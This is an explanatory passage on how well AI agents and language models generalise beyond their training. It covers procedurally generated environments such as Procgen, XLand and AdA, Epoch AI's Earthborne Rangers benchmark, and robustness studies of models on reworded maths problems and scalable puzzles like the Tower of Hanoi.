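Between a new level and a new game there are many intermediate steps. A researcher who controls a generator's parameters can take them one at a time. Kirk and colleagues give an example with two parameters, friction and gravity. During training, either friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity varies between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. The test levels can then be of three kinds:

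| Kind of test | Friction | Gravity | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | 0.5 | 1 | Nothing except the level itself |
| Combinatorial interpolation | 0.5 | 0.5 | The combination of two familiar values |
| Extrapolation | 1.1 | 1.5 | Values outside the training ranges |

They expect extrapolation to be harder than interpolation, and hardest for categories with no natural order, such as a new type of object. They see no reason to expect a policy trained with standard reinforcement learning to act correctly on values unlike any in its training. The policy would need something more to extrapolate, such as built-in knowledge, experience from related environments, or a way to adapt during the test.

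Procgen was not built for such tests, because a seed sets all of a level's features at once. Researchers can change the number of training levels but cannot, for instance, generate the same maze with more gravity. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend generators that randomise some features and let researchers control others. The generators they praise for this include Obstacle Tower, one of Chollet's examples of a merely local test.

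Extrapolation is not the same as broad generalisation, which requires handling situations the developers did not foresee. An agent that solves mazes larger than any it trained on has extrapolated, but any developer of a maze agent can foresee larger mazes.

Success outside one range is also weak evidence of success outside the others. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) studied networks that receive a picture of a maze and draw the route. One network, trained only on 9 by 9 mazes, could repeat its calculation as often as needed. With 3,000 repetitions, it solved all 100 test mazes at every size up to 99 by 99. Judged by maze size alone, it seems to have learned a general algorithm.

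But every training maze had started in a dead end. When the start could be anywhere, the network's accuracy on 9 by 9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%. It also failed on most mazes with loops. Its outputs closely resembled those of dead-end filling, a method that blocks off dead ends until only the route remains. That method cannot remove loops, but it works from any starting point, so the network had learned only an approximation to it. Knutson and colleagues then retrained such networks on more varied mazes. Including even a tiny share of mazes with loops greatly improved results on such mazes, but the added variety did not make the networks better at extrapolating.

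Other maze solvers fail on mazes of a different size from those they were trained on. *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction* (2024) reports that models trained on 20 by 20 mazes solved no larger ones. A model trained to predict several steps at once also solved none of the 10 by 10 mazes, but it solved all of them when the researchers placed each one in the corner of a random 20 by 20 maze. The unfamiliar format therefore caused its failure on small mazes, and a forecaster who relied on the score of zero would have underestimated its skill.

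### Moving agents between generators

The most direct test of carry-over is to train on one generator and test on another. Jestel and colleagues did this with four generators, which produce open spaces with scattered obstacles, mazes, networks of irregular passages, and layouts assembled from tiles, such as warehouses and caverns. They trained four specialists, each on a different generator, and a fifth policy on all four, and repeated the training three times. They then tested each policy on 1,000 maps from every generator. The table gives the percentage of maps on which the robot reached its goal.

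| Trained on | Scattered obstacles | Mazes | Passages | Tile layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered obstacles | 99.5 | 3.3 | 49.6 | 50.5 |
| Mazes | 84.6 | 75.1 | 65.5 | 41.9 |
| Passages | 93.6 | 50.9 | 96.9 | 80.4 |
| Tile layouts | 98.7 | 58.9 | 93.5 | 93.4 |
| All four | 99.1 | 76.7 | 97.0 | 93.2 |

The specialist in scattered obstacles had the highest score on its own generator (99.5%) but the lowest average on the other three (34.5%). In mazes, it drove straight towards the goal and hit a wall. The tile specialist scored lower on its own generator but averaged 83.7% on the other three. A forecaster who saw only each specialist's held-out score on its own generator would have wrongly picked the scattered-obstacle specialist as the most adaptable.

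Training on the hardest maps did not produce the best generalisation either. The maze specialist averaged 64.0% on the other generators, less than the specialists in passages and tile layouts. It had learned to move at a speed that suited corridors, and in open spaces it often overshot the goal and circled it until time ran out.

On each generator's maps, the policy trained on all four generators either beat the specialist trained on that generator alone or came within half a point of it, with only about a quarter as much practice on those maps. This shows that training on a mix of maps did little harm to performance on any one kind. It is not evidence that the policy would generalise to a new generator, because all four were used in training. To test that, the researchers would have to leave one generator out of training and test on it. They also tried the policy on a real robot. It crossed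 a room with tables, traffic cones and footballs, but in a maze-like layout it drove into the same dead end twice and never reached the goal.

Levels designed by people are another test of this kind, and Justesen and colleagues' results on them varied widely between games. Their Frogger agents succeeded on generated levels but failed on every human-designed one. In Solarfox, where the player collects gems while dodging bullets, an agent earned 63% of the maximum score on generated levels and between 45% and 76% on the five human-designed ones. This result comes from a single training run. In Boulderdash, where the player digs for gems under falling rocks, agents earned 28% of the maximum on generated levels and at most 20% on human-designed ones.

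The researchers compared the layouts statistically to see why. In Solarfox, the human-designed levels fell into the same groups as the generated ones. In Boulderdash, they all differed greatly from the generated levels, which were more varied and cave-like. One human-designed Frogger level had a river in the starting row, which the generator never produces. The researchers could not fully explain the failure on the other Frogger levels, some of which resembled generated ones.

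Avalon tests whether agents can combine skills. It has a separate generator for each of 20 tasks, but the physics and reward are the same in all of them. In the climbing task, for example, the generator always puts the food where the agent has to climb to reach it. Albrecht and colleagues trained agents on 16 basic tasks, then tested them on those and on four tasks that require several basic skills in one world. On a scale where random play scores 0 and humans score 1, the agents averaged between 0.20 and 0.27 on the basic tasks and between 0.02 and 0.04 on the combined ones.

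The drop may simply reflect the difficulty of passing several obstacles in a row, rather than a failure to carry skills over. If an agent has a 25% chance of getting past each obstacle and meets three in a row, it succeeds less than 2% of the time even if its skills carry over perfectly. Agents that had also trained on the combined tasks did no better on them, which supports this explanation. There was also evidence of transfer, since agents that trained on climbing alone could not learn it, while those that trained on many tasks together partly mastered it.

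### A generator that keeps learning

Adding more generators raises the limit on what a test can contain, but the result is still a fixed program. Chollet's remedy is a "teacher" program that keeps learning. It searches for tasks that are new and challenging for a particular "student" program but still solvable. The tasks improve as the students do. To keep producing new tasks, the teacher should also draw on an outside source of complexity, such as the real world.

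In unsupervised environment design methods such as PAIRED, a teacher already adapts levels to the student. But the teacher usually searches a space of levels that a designer defined in advance, so the limit that worries Chollet still applies.

A teacher of this kind would be hard to use for forecasting. If it gives every student tasks at the edge of that student's ability, weak and strong students may both succeed about half the time, and the average score may stay flat for years while the students improve. Forecasters would need a common set of tasks to compare students from different years, and the organisers would have to keep it secret so that developers could not practise on it.

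## XLand and learning during the test

In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind trained agents in XLand, a simulated 3D environment where a program generates the rules of the games as well as their maps. The agents scored points in games they had never played, including hide and seek. How general their ability is depends on how much the games differ, and on whether the agents worked out what to do or just tried things until something worked.

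### Games written by a program

An XLand task combines a world, a game and other players. The generator builds a world by fitting blocks and ramps together on a grid and adding movable cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs, each black, purple or yellow. Every player gets one of two gadgets. One freezes an object in place for five seconds, and the other removes an object or a player for three seconds and then returns it to where it started.

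The game gives each player a goal, which the generator assembles from simple conditions, such as holding an object, seeing it, being near it or not being near it. A goal can have several options, and each option can require several conditions at once. For instance, a player might have to hold a purple sphere near a yellow one, or else see an opponent. The player's reward in state $s$ is

$$r(s)=\max_i\,\min_j\,\phi_{ij}(s)$$

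Here $\phi_{ij}(s)$ is 1 if condition $j$ of option $i$ holds and 0 otherwise. The minimum is 1 only when every condition in an option holds, and the maximum is 1 when at least one option has all its conditions met.

In hide and seek, the seeker's goal is to see the hider, and the hider's goal is to stay unseen. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes, and a player scores 1 for every step in which its goal holds, for a maximum return of 900. The agent receives a picture from its own viewpoint and a coded description of its goal. It does not see the reward or the other players' goals, so it has to judge from the picture whether it has succeeded.

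These few ingredients allow a huge number of tasks. Stooke and colleagues calculate that a 9 by 9 grid has more than $10^{16}$ possible layouts and that about 200 conditions are enough for more than $10^{37}$ two-player games.

### Selecting the training tasks

Most randomly drawn tasks are too easy or too hard for an agent to learn much from. So before the agent trains on a task, it and a player that acts at random each try the task ten times. The program accepts the task only if the agent rarely gets a high score but nearly always beats the random player by some margin, and the random player does badly. In one example from the paper, the program rejects any task on which the agent scores more than 450 in even one of its ten attempts.

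The best thresholds change as agents improve, so the researchers trained several agents at once, each with its own thresholds. From time to time they replaced a weaker agent with a copy of a stronger one and altered the copy's thresholds slightly. Training ran for five generations, and each new generation started by imitating the best agent of the previous one. In the first two generations, agents earned rewards for reaching a goal and then undoing it, which encouraged them to explore. In a test of the later stages of training, removing task selection reduced performance by about 65%.

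DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) reports that each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million tasks, which combined about 700,000 games with 4,000 worlds. At 900 steps per episode, this is about 222 million episodes, or roughly 845 years of play at normal speed. That averages only about 65 episodes per task, whereas a CoinRun agent with 100 training levels plays each level about 20,000 times, so memorising individual tasks would have been much less useful in XLand.

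### Percentiles instead of an average

The highest possible return differs greatly between XLand tasks, because the agent starts next to the object it needs in some tasks and has to search for it in others. A simple average of returns would give the most weight to tasks with high returns, and could hide complete failure on a small share of tasks.

Stooke and colleagues therefore divided the agent's score in each game by an estimate of the best achievable score. Nobody knows the true maximum, so they used the score of the best mixture of agents they had trained. They then sorted the results from worst to best and reported the percentiles up to the median. A 10th percentile of 80%, for example, means the agent got at least 80% of the estimated best score in nine games out of ten. One agent counts as better than another only if it is at least as good at every reported percentile and better at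 one or more.

Suppose agent F gets the full reference score in 45% of games and zero in the rest, while agent G gets 40% of the reference score in every game. F has the higher average, but G is ahead at every percentile up to the median. Comparing percentiles therefore favours breadth, as the researchers intended. However, a score of 100% only means that an agent matched DeepMind's other agents, so a forecaster cannot treat it as mastery or compare it with scores from another environment.

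### Results on new games

The researchers kept 1,678 combinations of game and world for testing and ran each with seven different co-players. These were the results after the second generation, which had trained mainly to explore, and after the fifth:

| Measure on held-out tasks | Generation 2 | Generation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with any reward | 91% | 95% |
| 10th percentile of normalised score | 23% | 82% |
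| Median normalised score | 79% | 112% |

The final agent failed to get any reward only on tasks that people could not do either, such as making an uncooperative opponent hold an object. Getting some reward is weak evidence of skill, because a single step of reward is enough, and a step lasts about an eighth of a second. The 10th percentile score is better evidence. It rose from 23% to 82% while the share of tasks with any reward hardly changed.

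Stooke and colleagues also designed 42 tasks by hand and kept them out of training. The final agent averaged 585 out of 900 on these. In hide and seek, it followed its opponent closely when seeking and moved away when hiding, often up a ramp and round to the far side of a platform. In capture the flag, it usually took the opponent's cube and found its way back to base, whereas the previous generation's agent had often got lost.

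The agent failed other hand-designed tasks. In one, a chasm separated it from its target. It could have built a ramp across, but it fell in and could not get out. It also failed when it had to build several ramps to climb several floors. In another task, the agent had to get a co-player onto a particular floor. The co-player followed the agent everywhere, so the agent only had to walk there, but it never discovered this.

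The researchers then gave the agent another 100 million steps of training on each of several hand-designed tasks. Its average return on them rose from 39% of the maximum to 77%. Agents trained from scratch for the same number of steps averaged 9% and usually got no reward at all. This is clear evidence of transfer, since practice on other games made the new ones much faster to learn. After the extra training, the agent could also lead the co-player to the right floor in an easy version of that task. The paper reports an average improvement of 340%, although the average return only about doubled, probably because tasks with very low initial returns dominate an average of percentages. The extra training took about 30 minutes of computing time but contained about five months of play at normal speed.

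### How general the agents were

DeepMind described the agents as "starting to be generally capable within this task space", which limits the claim to XLand. XLand varies the layout, the objects' positions, the goals and the other players, but the physics, controls and gadgets stay the same. Every test took place inside XLand.

An agent may not need to cope with different physical laws to be useful, since humans also live under a single set. But people still have to learn how particular materials, tools and machines behave, often well into adult life. An XLand agent practises with the same few shapes and gadgets for hundreds of years of simulated play. Its success in a new game is evidence that it can pursue a new goal by familiar means, but provides little evidence about whether it could learn how an unfamiliar object works.

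The goals are also less varied than one would expect from their number. Hide and seek was never a training game, but agents had trained on games in which they had to see an opponent who was pursuing some other goal. The test game therefore combined familiar conditions in a new way, which Kirk and colleagues would call combinatorial interpolation. Some ordinary goals, such as visiting the red floor first and the blue floor second, cannot occur because the reward depends only on the current state.

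The chasm is another example of a constant feature. The training worlds never contained a place the agent couldn't escape, so it had no chance to learn to avoid one. Every training world also had ramps to its upper floors, but the agent still solved a hand-designed task that had no ramp. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, froze the slab with its gadget and walked up it. So the agent sometimes succeeded outside the generator's range, but nobody could have predicted from its held-out scores which of these two tasks it would solve.

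The slab could have landed there by luck. In another example, the agent had to put a purple cube near both a black and a yellow one, while keeping the black and yellow cubes apart. The solution is a row with the purple cube in the middle. The agent shuffled the cubes for about 50 seconds until it reached this arrangement, and then it stopped. Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent may shuffle objects as a general fallback when it does not know what to do. DeepMind acknowledges that such behaviour often looks accidental, although it occurs consistently.

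Trial and error can produce a high success rate with little understanding. Suppose each random rearrangement takes four seconds and has a 5% chance of meeting the goal. An agent that tries 30 arrangements in two minutes has a 79% chance of success. It still needs to recognise the right arrangement and leave it alone, which takes skill when it cannot see its reward. The researchers found that the network's internal activity indicated whether the goal was currently met. But recognising a solution is easier than planning one. The return reflects part of this difference, because an agent that needs 50 seconds to succeed can earn at most 58% of the maximum. The share of tasks with any reward does not, because it counts a slow success the same as an immediate one.

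A sceptic can accept all these results and conclude that the agents learned good general strategies for one large class of games. The paper claims only a little more. It describes agents that "appear to have broad ability" across the held-out tasks and suggests that they could adapt to more distant tasks with further training.

### Learning over repeated trials

A zero-shot score does not show whether an agent would do better on a second attempt. Suppose two agents both take 50 seconds to solve the cube puzzle. On the next attempt, one remembers the arrangement and rebuilds it in ten seconds, while the other starts shuffling the cubes again. To tell them apart, a tester has to let each agent repeat the task and keep its memory between attempts. The weights of its neural network stay fixed, so any improvement comes from what the agent remembers.

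Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023), also at DeepMind, built such a test in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. They extended XLand with rules that change objects. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, a purple cube might replace them both. The generator can hide all or part of a rule from the agent. It also adds dead ends, which use up objects the agent needs and can make the task impossible to finish.

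Each task consists of several trials of 10 to 40 seconds. The world resets after every trial, but the agent keeps its memory throughout the task. The researchers trained their agent, AdA (Adaptive Agent), on tasks with one to six trials, so that reinforcement learning rewarded it for using early discoveries in later trials. This is called meta-reinforcement learning, because the agent learns how to learn. They then tested it with up to 13 trials and counted only the score in the last one. They gave AdA the number of trials, so it could use the early ones to experiment.

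In one hand-designed task, AdA had to hold a black cube, but the world contained none. One hidden rule created the cube from a certain pair of objects, and another destroyed the ingredients if the agent combined the wrong pair. With only one or two trials, AdA tried combinations and either made the cube or destroyed the ingredients. With more trials, it collected and combined the right objects more and more efficiently. By the eighth trial, it did almost as well as a version of the agent with extra training on the test tasks.

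AdA improved with more trials on over 80% of 1,000 held-out generated tasks, with the largest gain between one trial and two. With a single trial, it matched an agent trained only on single trials, so learning to adapt had not made it worse at first attempts. A forecaster who saw only the single-trial scores would have concluded that the two agents were equally able.

Bauer and colleagues found that this ability depended on the agent's memory and on the range of its training tasks. Agents with an ordinary recurrent network, which compresses the past into a fixed-size summary, could not adapt in these tasks. Agents that could look back at stored records of earlier moments adapted well. Agents also did better when the program selected their tasks from a pool of 25 billion instead of 200 million, and the benefit was greater for a larger network. Agents trained on at most six trials stopped improving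 after 13 trials. Agents with a longer memory that trained on up to 24 trials kept improving in sessions of more than 30 minutes.

### The comparison with human players

The researchers recruited 100 people to play 30 hand-designed tasks. A person cannot forget a task and start again, so each player attempted each task only once, with one, two, three, five or eight trials. This gave about 19 results for each combination of task and number of trials. Median scores rose with more trials for both AdA and the human players, and AdA's rose at least as steeply, especially over the first few trials.

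Some players reported a delay between their actions and the picture, which may have lowered their scores. The researchers therefore also rescaled the results by the highest score each group reached. This makes the speed of improvement easier to compare, but it removes any difference in how well the two groups eventually played. People solved a task that AdA did not, in which one object had to serve as a tool for moving another, a situation that is extremely rare in XLand. AdA solved some tasks that people failed, probably because those tasks required very precise control.

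"Human timescale" refers only to the time spent on the new task. The human players had completed 23 practice tasks in XLand, while AdA had trained for 100 billion steps, or more than 400 years at its normal speed of play. People have a lifetime of experience with objects, but hardly any with XLand's rules. Under Chollet's formula, all of AdA's relevant training would count as experience and lower its score.

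AdA's results answer part of the objection about fixed physics, since the agent had to discover new rules about how objects behave. But every rule has the same form, in which meeting a condition removes some objects and may create others, and AdA had practised discovering such rules throughout its training. Its success shows that a generator can train an agent to learn quickly within its own family of tasks, but leaves open whether the agent would learn quickly on other kinds of tasks.

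### Learning a board game by playing it

Earthborne Rangers is a card-based board game in which the player explores a wilderness and completes missions. People designed its rules rather than generating them procedurally, and the game is obscure enough that AI developers are unlikely to have trained their models on it. This makes it a useful test of learning outside a family of practised tasks. For *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (1 July 2026), the research organisation Epoch AI had language models play the game's opening section 10 or 30 times. The models had the rulebook, a card database and a map, and they could write notes for later attempts. Only the last fifth of their games counted, so they could use the rest to learn.

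Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve over 30 games. All three stayed far below an experienced human player, who completed 20 of the 21 objectives. Newer models scored somewhat higher than those of a year earlier, but only because they started higher.

Epoch AI also looked at how the models played. In this game, a form of damage called fatigue removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. The expert took about 0.6 points of fatigue per round, compared with 3.5 for random play and 2.1 for both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. The models also explored very little. Each used a single type of deck in at least half of its practice games, although 32 broad types were available.

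Either poor notes or an inability to act on good ones could explain why the models learned nothing. To find out which, Epoch AI gave them a strategy guide with an experienced player's advice. They completed 2 to 3.5 more objectives but remained well below the expert, so poor note-taking was only part of the problem. A later guide with more specific steps had a larger effect, which suggests that part of the remaining difficulty may have been turning general advice into moves.

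The July result did not last long. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, as of 4 December 2026, frontier models score above the median human on average and occasionally match the best. The human figures come from 13 people with varying experience, the best of whom completed all 21 objectives. The turning point was GPT-6 Astra, whose score jumped because it exploited a card that avoids much of the game's fatigue and travel, as the best human player had done.

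In September Epoch AI banned the card because it wanted to measure learning across the whole game, not the discovery of one trick. But the trick is legitimate play, and finding it is arguably a kind of learning. Epoch AI checked several other leading models and found that the ban made no significant difference to their scores, so it is reasonable to keep the older scores on the same chart.

A model may score highly because it played well from the start, not because it learned by playing. To measure learning, Epoch AI now runs each model twice, once with ten games and once with two, and takes the better of the last two games in each run. The difference is the model's learning score. In July these scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had completed five more objectives with ten games than with two in one setting, and other frontier models had gained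 two or three.

This comparison is more reliable than one between the July scores and later ones. Epoch AI first averaged the final games, then switched to taking the better of the last two, which raises scores even if the model plays no better. If a model's results vary with a standard deviation of two objectives, the better of two games will average about 1.1 objectives above the model's mean. The learning score avoids this problem because both runs use the better of two games.

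Scores still depend on the harness, the software that manages the model's memory and tools. A long run exceeds what a model can hold in memory, so the harness periodically replaces the record of the run with a summary. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher when the harness did this at 250,000 tokens (pieces of text) than when it did so near the model's limit, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. An outside audit by Generality Labs concluded that the test may measure learning but does not bring out the models' full ability, and recommended making them reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it regards keeping good notes as part of the skill being tested.

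The models' gains are not directly comparable with people's. Epoch AI measured human learning as the difference between a person's scores in their first and last games, and people may have scored lower in their first games because they knew those games did not count. The test also covers only the first five days of a campaign that lasts 20 to 25 days. Even so, a forecaster who took July's flat curves as evidence of a lasting limit on learning from practice would have been wrong within about three months.

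## Language models on generated tasks

Epoch AI chose an obscure board game because language models learn from a vast amount of text during pretraining, before they are tested. That text may include a game's rules, guides to playing it, and even the source code of the program that generates its levels. Researchers can list every level a CoinRun agent has played because it starts with random weights, but they rarely have such a list for a language model.

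### New levels of familiar games

Suppose a language model has to solve a newly generated maze without loops. It cannot have memorised that maze, but it has probably read that keeping one hand on the wall leads to the exit. If it solves the maze, it can apply a general rule to a new level, which counts as abstracted competence. But the test gives no evidence that the model could have found the rule itself. Testing on held-out levels therefore still detects memorisation of levels, but it is a poor guide to how the model would do in a game that nobody has written about.

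Competition results suggest that having seen problems in training can raise language models' scores considerably. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) has new problems every year. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) note in *The Illusion of Thinking* that people did better on the 2025 problems than on the 2024 ones, while the language models tested did worse. The most likely explanation is that some of the 2024 problems were in the models' training data. This evidence is indirect, since the two sets may differ in other ways that affect only models' scores.

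### New names and numbers

A more direct test is to change the details of a well-known problem and see whether the score drops. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) did this with 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of more than 8,000 school maths problems. The researchers turned each question into a template with blanks for details such as names, foods and numbers. A program filled in the blanks to produce 50 variants of each question, subject to conditions such as one number being divisible by another. The researchers then tested 25 models on the variants.

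For 21 of the models, the score on the original questions was in the upper half of the range of scores on the variants. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the original questions had leaked into the training data. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models they tested, scored only negligibly lower on the variants than on the original questions.

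Mirzadeh and colleagues also added irrelevant remarks to the questions. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and got 185. Such remarks lowered scores by up to 65%. The researchers concluded that the models were imitating solutions from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

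Part of their evidence was that scores varied between sets of variants, by more than 12 percentage points for one model and about 15 for another. But occasional random errors would produce a similar spread. If a model has an independent 80% chance of getting each question right, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores typically differ by about 18 points.

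Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the main experiment with 20 of the original models, all with fewer than 30 billion parameters. The change in score was statistically significant for only eight. They also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the original questions, which makes the arithmetic harder. After they allowed for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight. The larger numbers also weaken the argument from the 21 models, because all 21 answered the same questions and slightly harder variants would have lowered all their scores together.

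A drop that is not statistically significant may still be real. With 100 original questions, a score of 80% has a standard error of 4 points, so the test can easily miss a drop of 2 or 3 points. The clearest cases of imitation in the new analysis were Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B. Their scores dropped only when the prompt used the usual GSM8K wording, and larger numbers in the questions could not explain the drops.

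Random variants may also make models look more reliable than they are. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, searched each template for the variants hardest for a given model. The search changes one blank at a time and keeps the versions where the model's working departs most from its correct solutions to the same template. The resulting drops in performance were up to five times as large as with random variants. These results are close to the worst case, so they are not comparable with average scores. The models tested, from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-4 families, were fairly old by 2026.

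### Results for models from 2025 and 2026

For the strongest models, the drop in accuracy on reworded problems had almost disappeared by late 2025. For *MathRobust-LV*, Kirtane, Khanna and Relan (2025) rewrote 130 harder school and competition problems with new stories and variable names but the same numbers. GPT-5 scored 97.7% on the originals and 96.9% on the new versions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 96.1% and 96.4%. With 130 problems, neither difference is distinguishable from zero. OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, fell from 75.4% to 63.8%.

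A model that scores 97% on new versions of benchmark problems may still have memorised the originals. However much it has memorised, its score on the originals can be at most 3 points higher. Memorisation therefore hardly matters for the score, but researchers need harder problems to find out whether it is still happening.

Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, altered the 100 questions behind GSM-Symbolic in seven ways, each with five levels or types. The stronger models, such as o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, handled rewording, typing errors and layout changes well. Gemini 2.5 Flash also handled added irrelevant material, the kind of change that had caused the largest drops in performance in 2024. But all four models did badly on questions with an impossible premise, calculating an answer instead of pointing out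 the problem. They also failed when the prompt contained contradictory instructions.

Results from April 2026 look less consistent. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), 13 transformations of the text of AIME problems reduced accuracy by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 52% for Claude 4.6 Opus and 47% for Qwen3-30B, an open model. According to Golsefid, the transformations include ciphers and reversed text. A model may therefore fail because it cannot decode the question, even if it could solve the underlying problem, so these drops are not evidence that the models had memorised the answers.

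### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Shojaee and colleagues wanted to avoid contaminated maths problems, so they used four puzzles whose size a program can set. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves $N$ disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least $2^N-1$ moves. In River Crossing, $N$ actors and their $N$ agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there too. In the other two puzzles, the player swaps two groups of checkers or rearranges stacks of blocks.

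Shojaee and colleagues tested reasoning models, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on puzzles of increasing size. Reinforcement learning has trained these models to write out long working before they answer. Each model had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list. Ordinary language models did as well as the reasoning models or better on small puzzles. The reasoning models were ahead on medium ones, but both kinds scored close to zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, scores began to collapse at seven or eight disks. The reasoning models also wrote less working as puzzles approached the size at which they failed, although they were well below their output limits. Giving them the solution method didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning tasks.

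Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, attributed the models' failures to the design of the test. Some of the River Crossing puzzles, those with six or more pairs and a boat for three, have no solution, yet the models scored zero for not solving them. In the Tower of Hanoi, a move takes about 10 tokens to write, so 13 disks need about 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 the models could use. Some models also wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves, several models wrote correct ones for 15 disks, though this was a preliminary test with few trials.

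The objection about impossible puzzles is right, and the revised version of the study leaves them out, along with towers of more than 12 disks. But Lawsen's explanation does not account for the rest of the results. With eight disks, the first mistake typically came around move 40 of 255, long before the models reached their output limit. Most models also failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

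A model asked to write a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi can recall one without working anything out, because the puzzle is a standard programming exercise. Shojaee and colleagues give a similar reason for not letting the models use programming tools. The same objection applies to their test, since the puzzle is familiar to a model that has read the solution method many times.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the explanation about output limits directly by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so long answers were only part of the difficulty. When two copies of the model worked together, they struggled with as few as four disks and often moved back and forth without making progress.

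### What a size setting measures

A collapse with size can happen even if a model is equally good at every move. As in the earlier example of a ten-step task, a model that gets each move right with probability $p$ completes $t$ moves with probability $p^t$. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this formula to relate accuracy on single steps to the length of task a model can complete. For the Tower of Hanoi it gives these success rates:

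| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |

A model that chooses each move in the Tower of Hanoi with 99% accuracy seems to collapse between five and eight disks, because longer solutions give it more chances to make an error, even though its accuracy per move has not fallen. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports evidence for this kind of explanation. The researchers labelled ten disks in random order, so that a memorised list of moves would be useless, and asked models for the first part of the solution. Accuracy collapsed as the requested part got longer, and the curve fitted a formula for the accumulation of small errors.

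A constant error rate cannot be the whole explanation, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks. With a constant error rate, the first mistake would tend to come at about the same point in both puzzles. "The Illusion of Diminishing Returns" also reports that accuracy per step changes over a long task.

The same size setting also produces puzzles that differ in length and difficulty. At size 10, the Tower of Hanoi takes at least 1,023 moves and the checkers puzzle 120. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) calculates that the number of moves in the blocks puzzle grows only in proportion to the number of blocks. Yet Lawsen points out that each Hanoi move is easy to work out, while finding the shortest solution to a large blocks puzzle can be extremely hard. The instructions were to find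 the shortest solution, although the simulator accepted any valid one.

Larger puzzles can be easier than smaller ones. In River Crossing with a boat for four, one actor and their agent can stay in the boat and ferry the other pairs across one at a time. Moving a hundred pairs this way takes 197 crossings but no planning ahead. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the puzzles with a boat for four. The hardest puzzles for the model had only four or five pairs and a boat for three.

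A model's familiarity with a puzzle may also affect its performance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed the 11-move River Crossing puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web has few examples of River Crossing with more than two pairs. They did not test this, but if they are right, adding pairs also made the puzzle less familiar.

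A forecaster who plots the size of the tasks a model can complete against time can misjudge the rate of progress, depending on how they measure size. If a model's error rate per move starts at 1% and halves every year, the longest task it completes at least half the time doubles each year, from 69 moves to 138 and then 277. In the Tower of Hanoi, this is progress from six disks to seven and then eight. Growth would look exponential on a chart of moves but slow and linear on a chart of disks.

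The size at which performance collapses also depends on the software around the model. Five months after the original study, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025) presented MAKER, a system that splits a long task into small pieces. MAKER solved a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes just over a million moves, without a mistake. Even a model with 99.99% accuracy per move would have practically no chance of doing this unaided. A short program can also solve the puzzle, so MAKER's success is evidence of reliable execution and not of an ability to discover solutions. Still, it shows that the collapse at eight disks was not a lasting limit on systems built from language models.

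### BALROG

Games test whether a model can act on what it knows over many steps. *BALROG* (2024) tests language models in six game environments, several of which generate new levels. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists them from easy to hard as BabyAI, Crafter, TextWorld, Baba Is AI, MiniHack and NetHack. In BabyAI the agent follows simple instructions in a grid of rooms, and in Crafter it gathers resources to survive.

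The baseline tests were zero-shot, so the models got no further training on the games. But a model could already know a great deal about NetHack, because players have been writing guides to it for decades. A new dungeon changes the map, but the monsters, items and rules remain as the guides describe them.

BALROG gives partial credit for progress. For NetHack, it uses a separate progress measure built from game data, so forecasters need not rely on the game's own score. In the original tests, models did reasonably well in the easier games but were very far from solving NetHack, despite whatever they had read about it. They did even worse when given pictures of the game as well as text.

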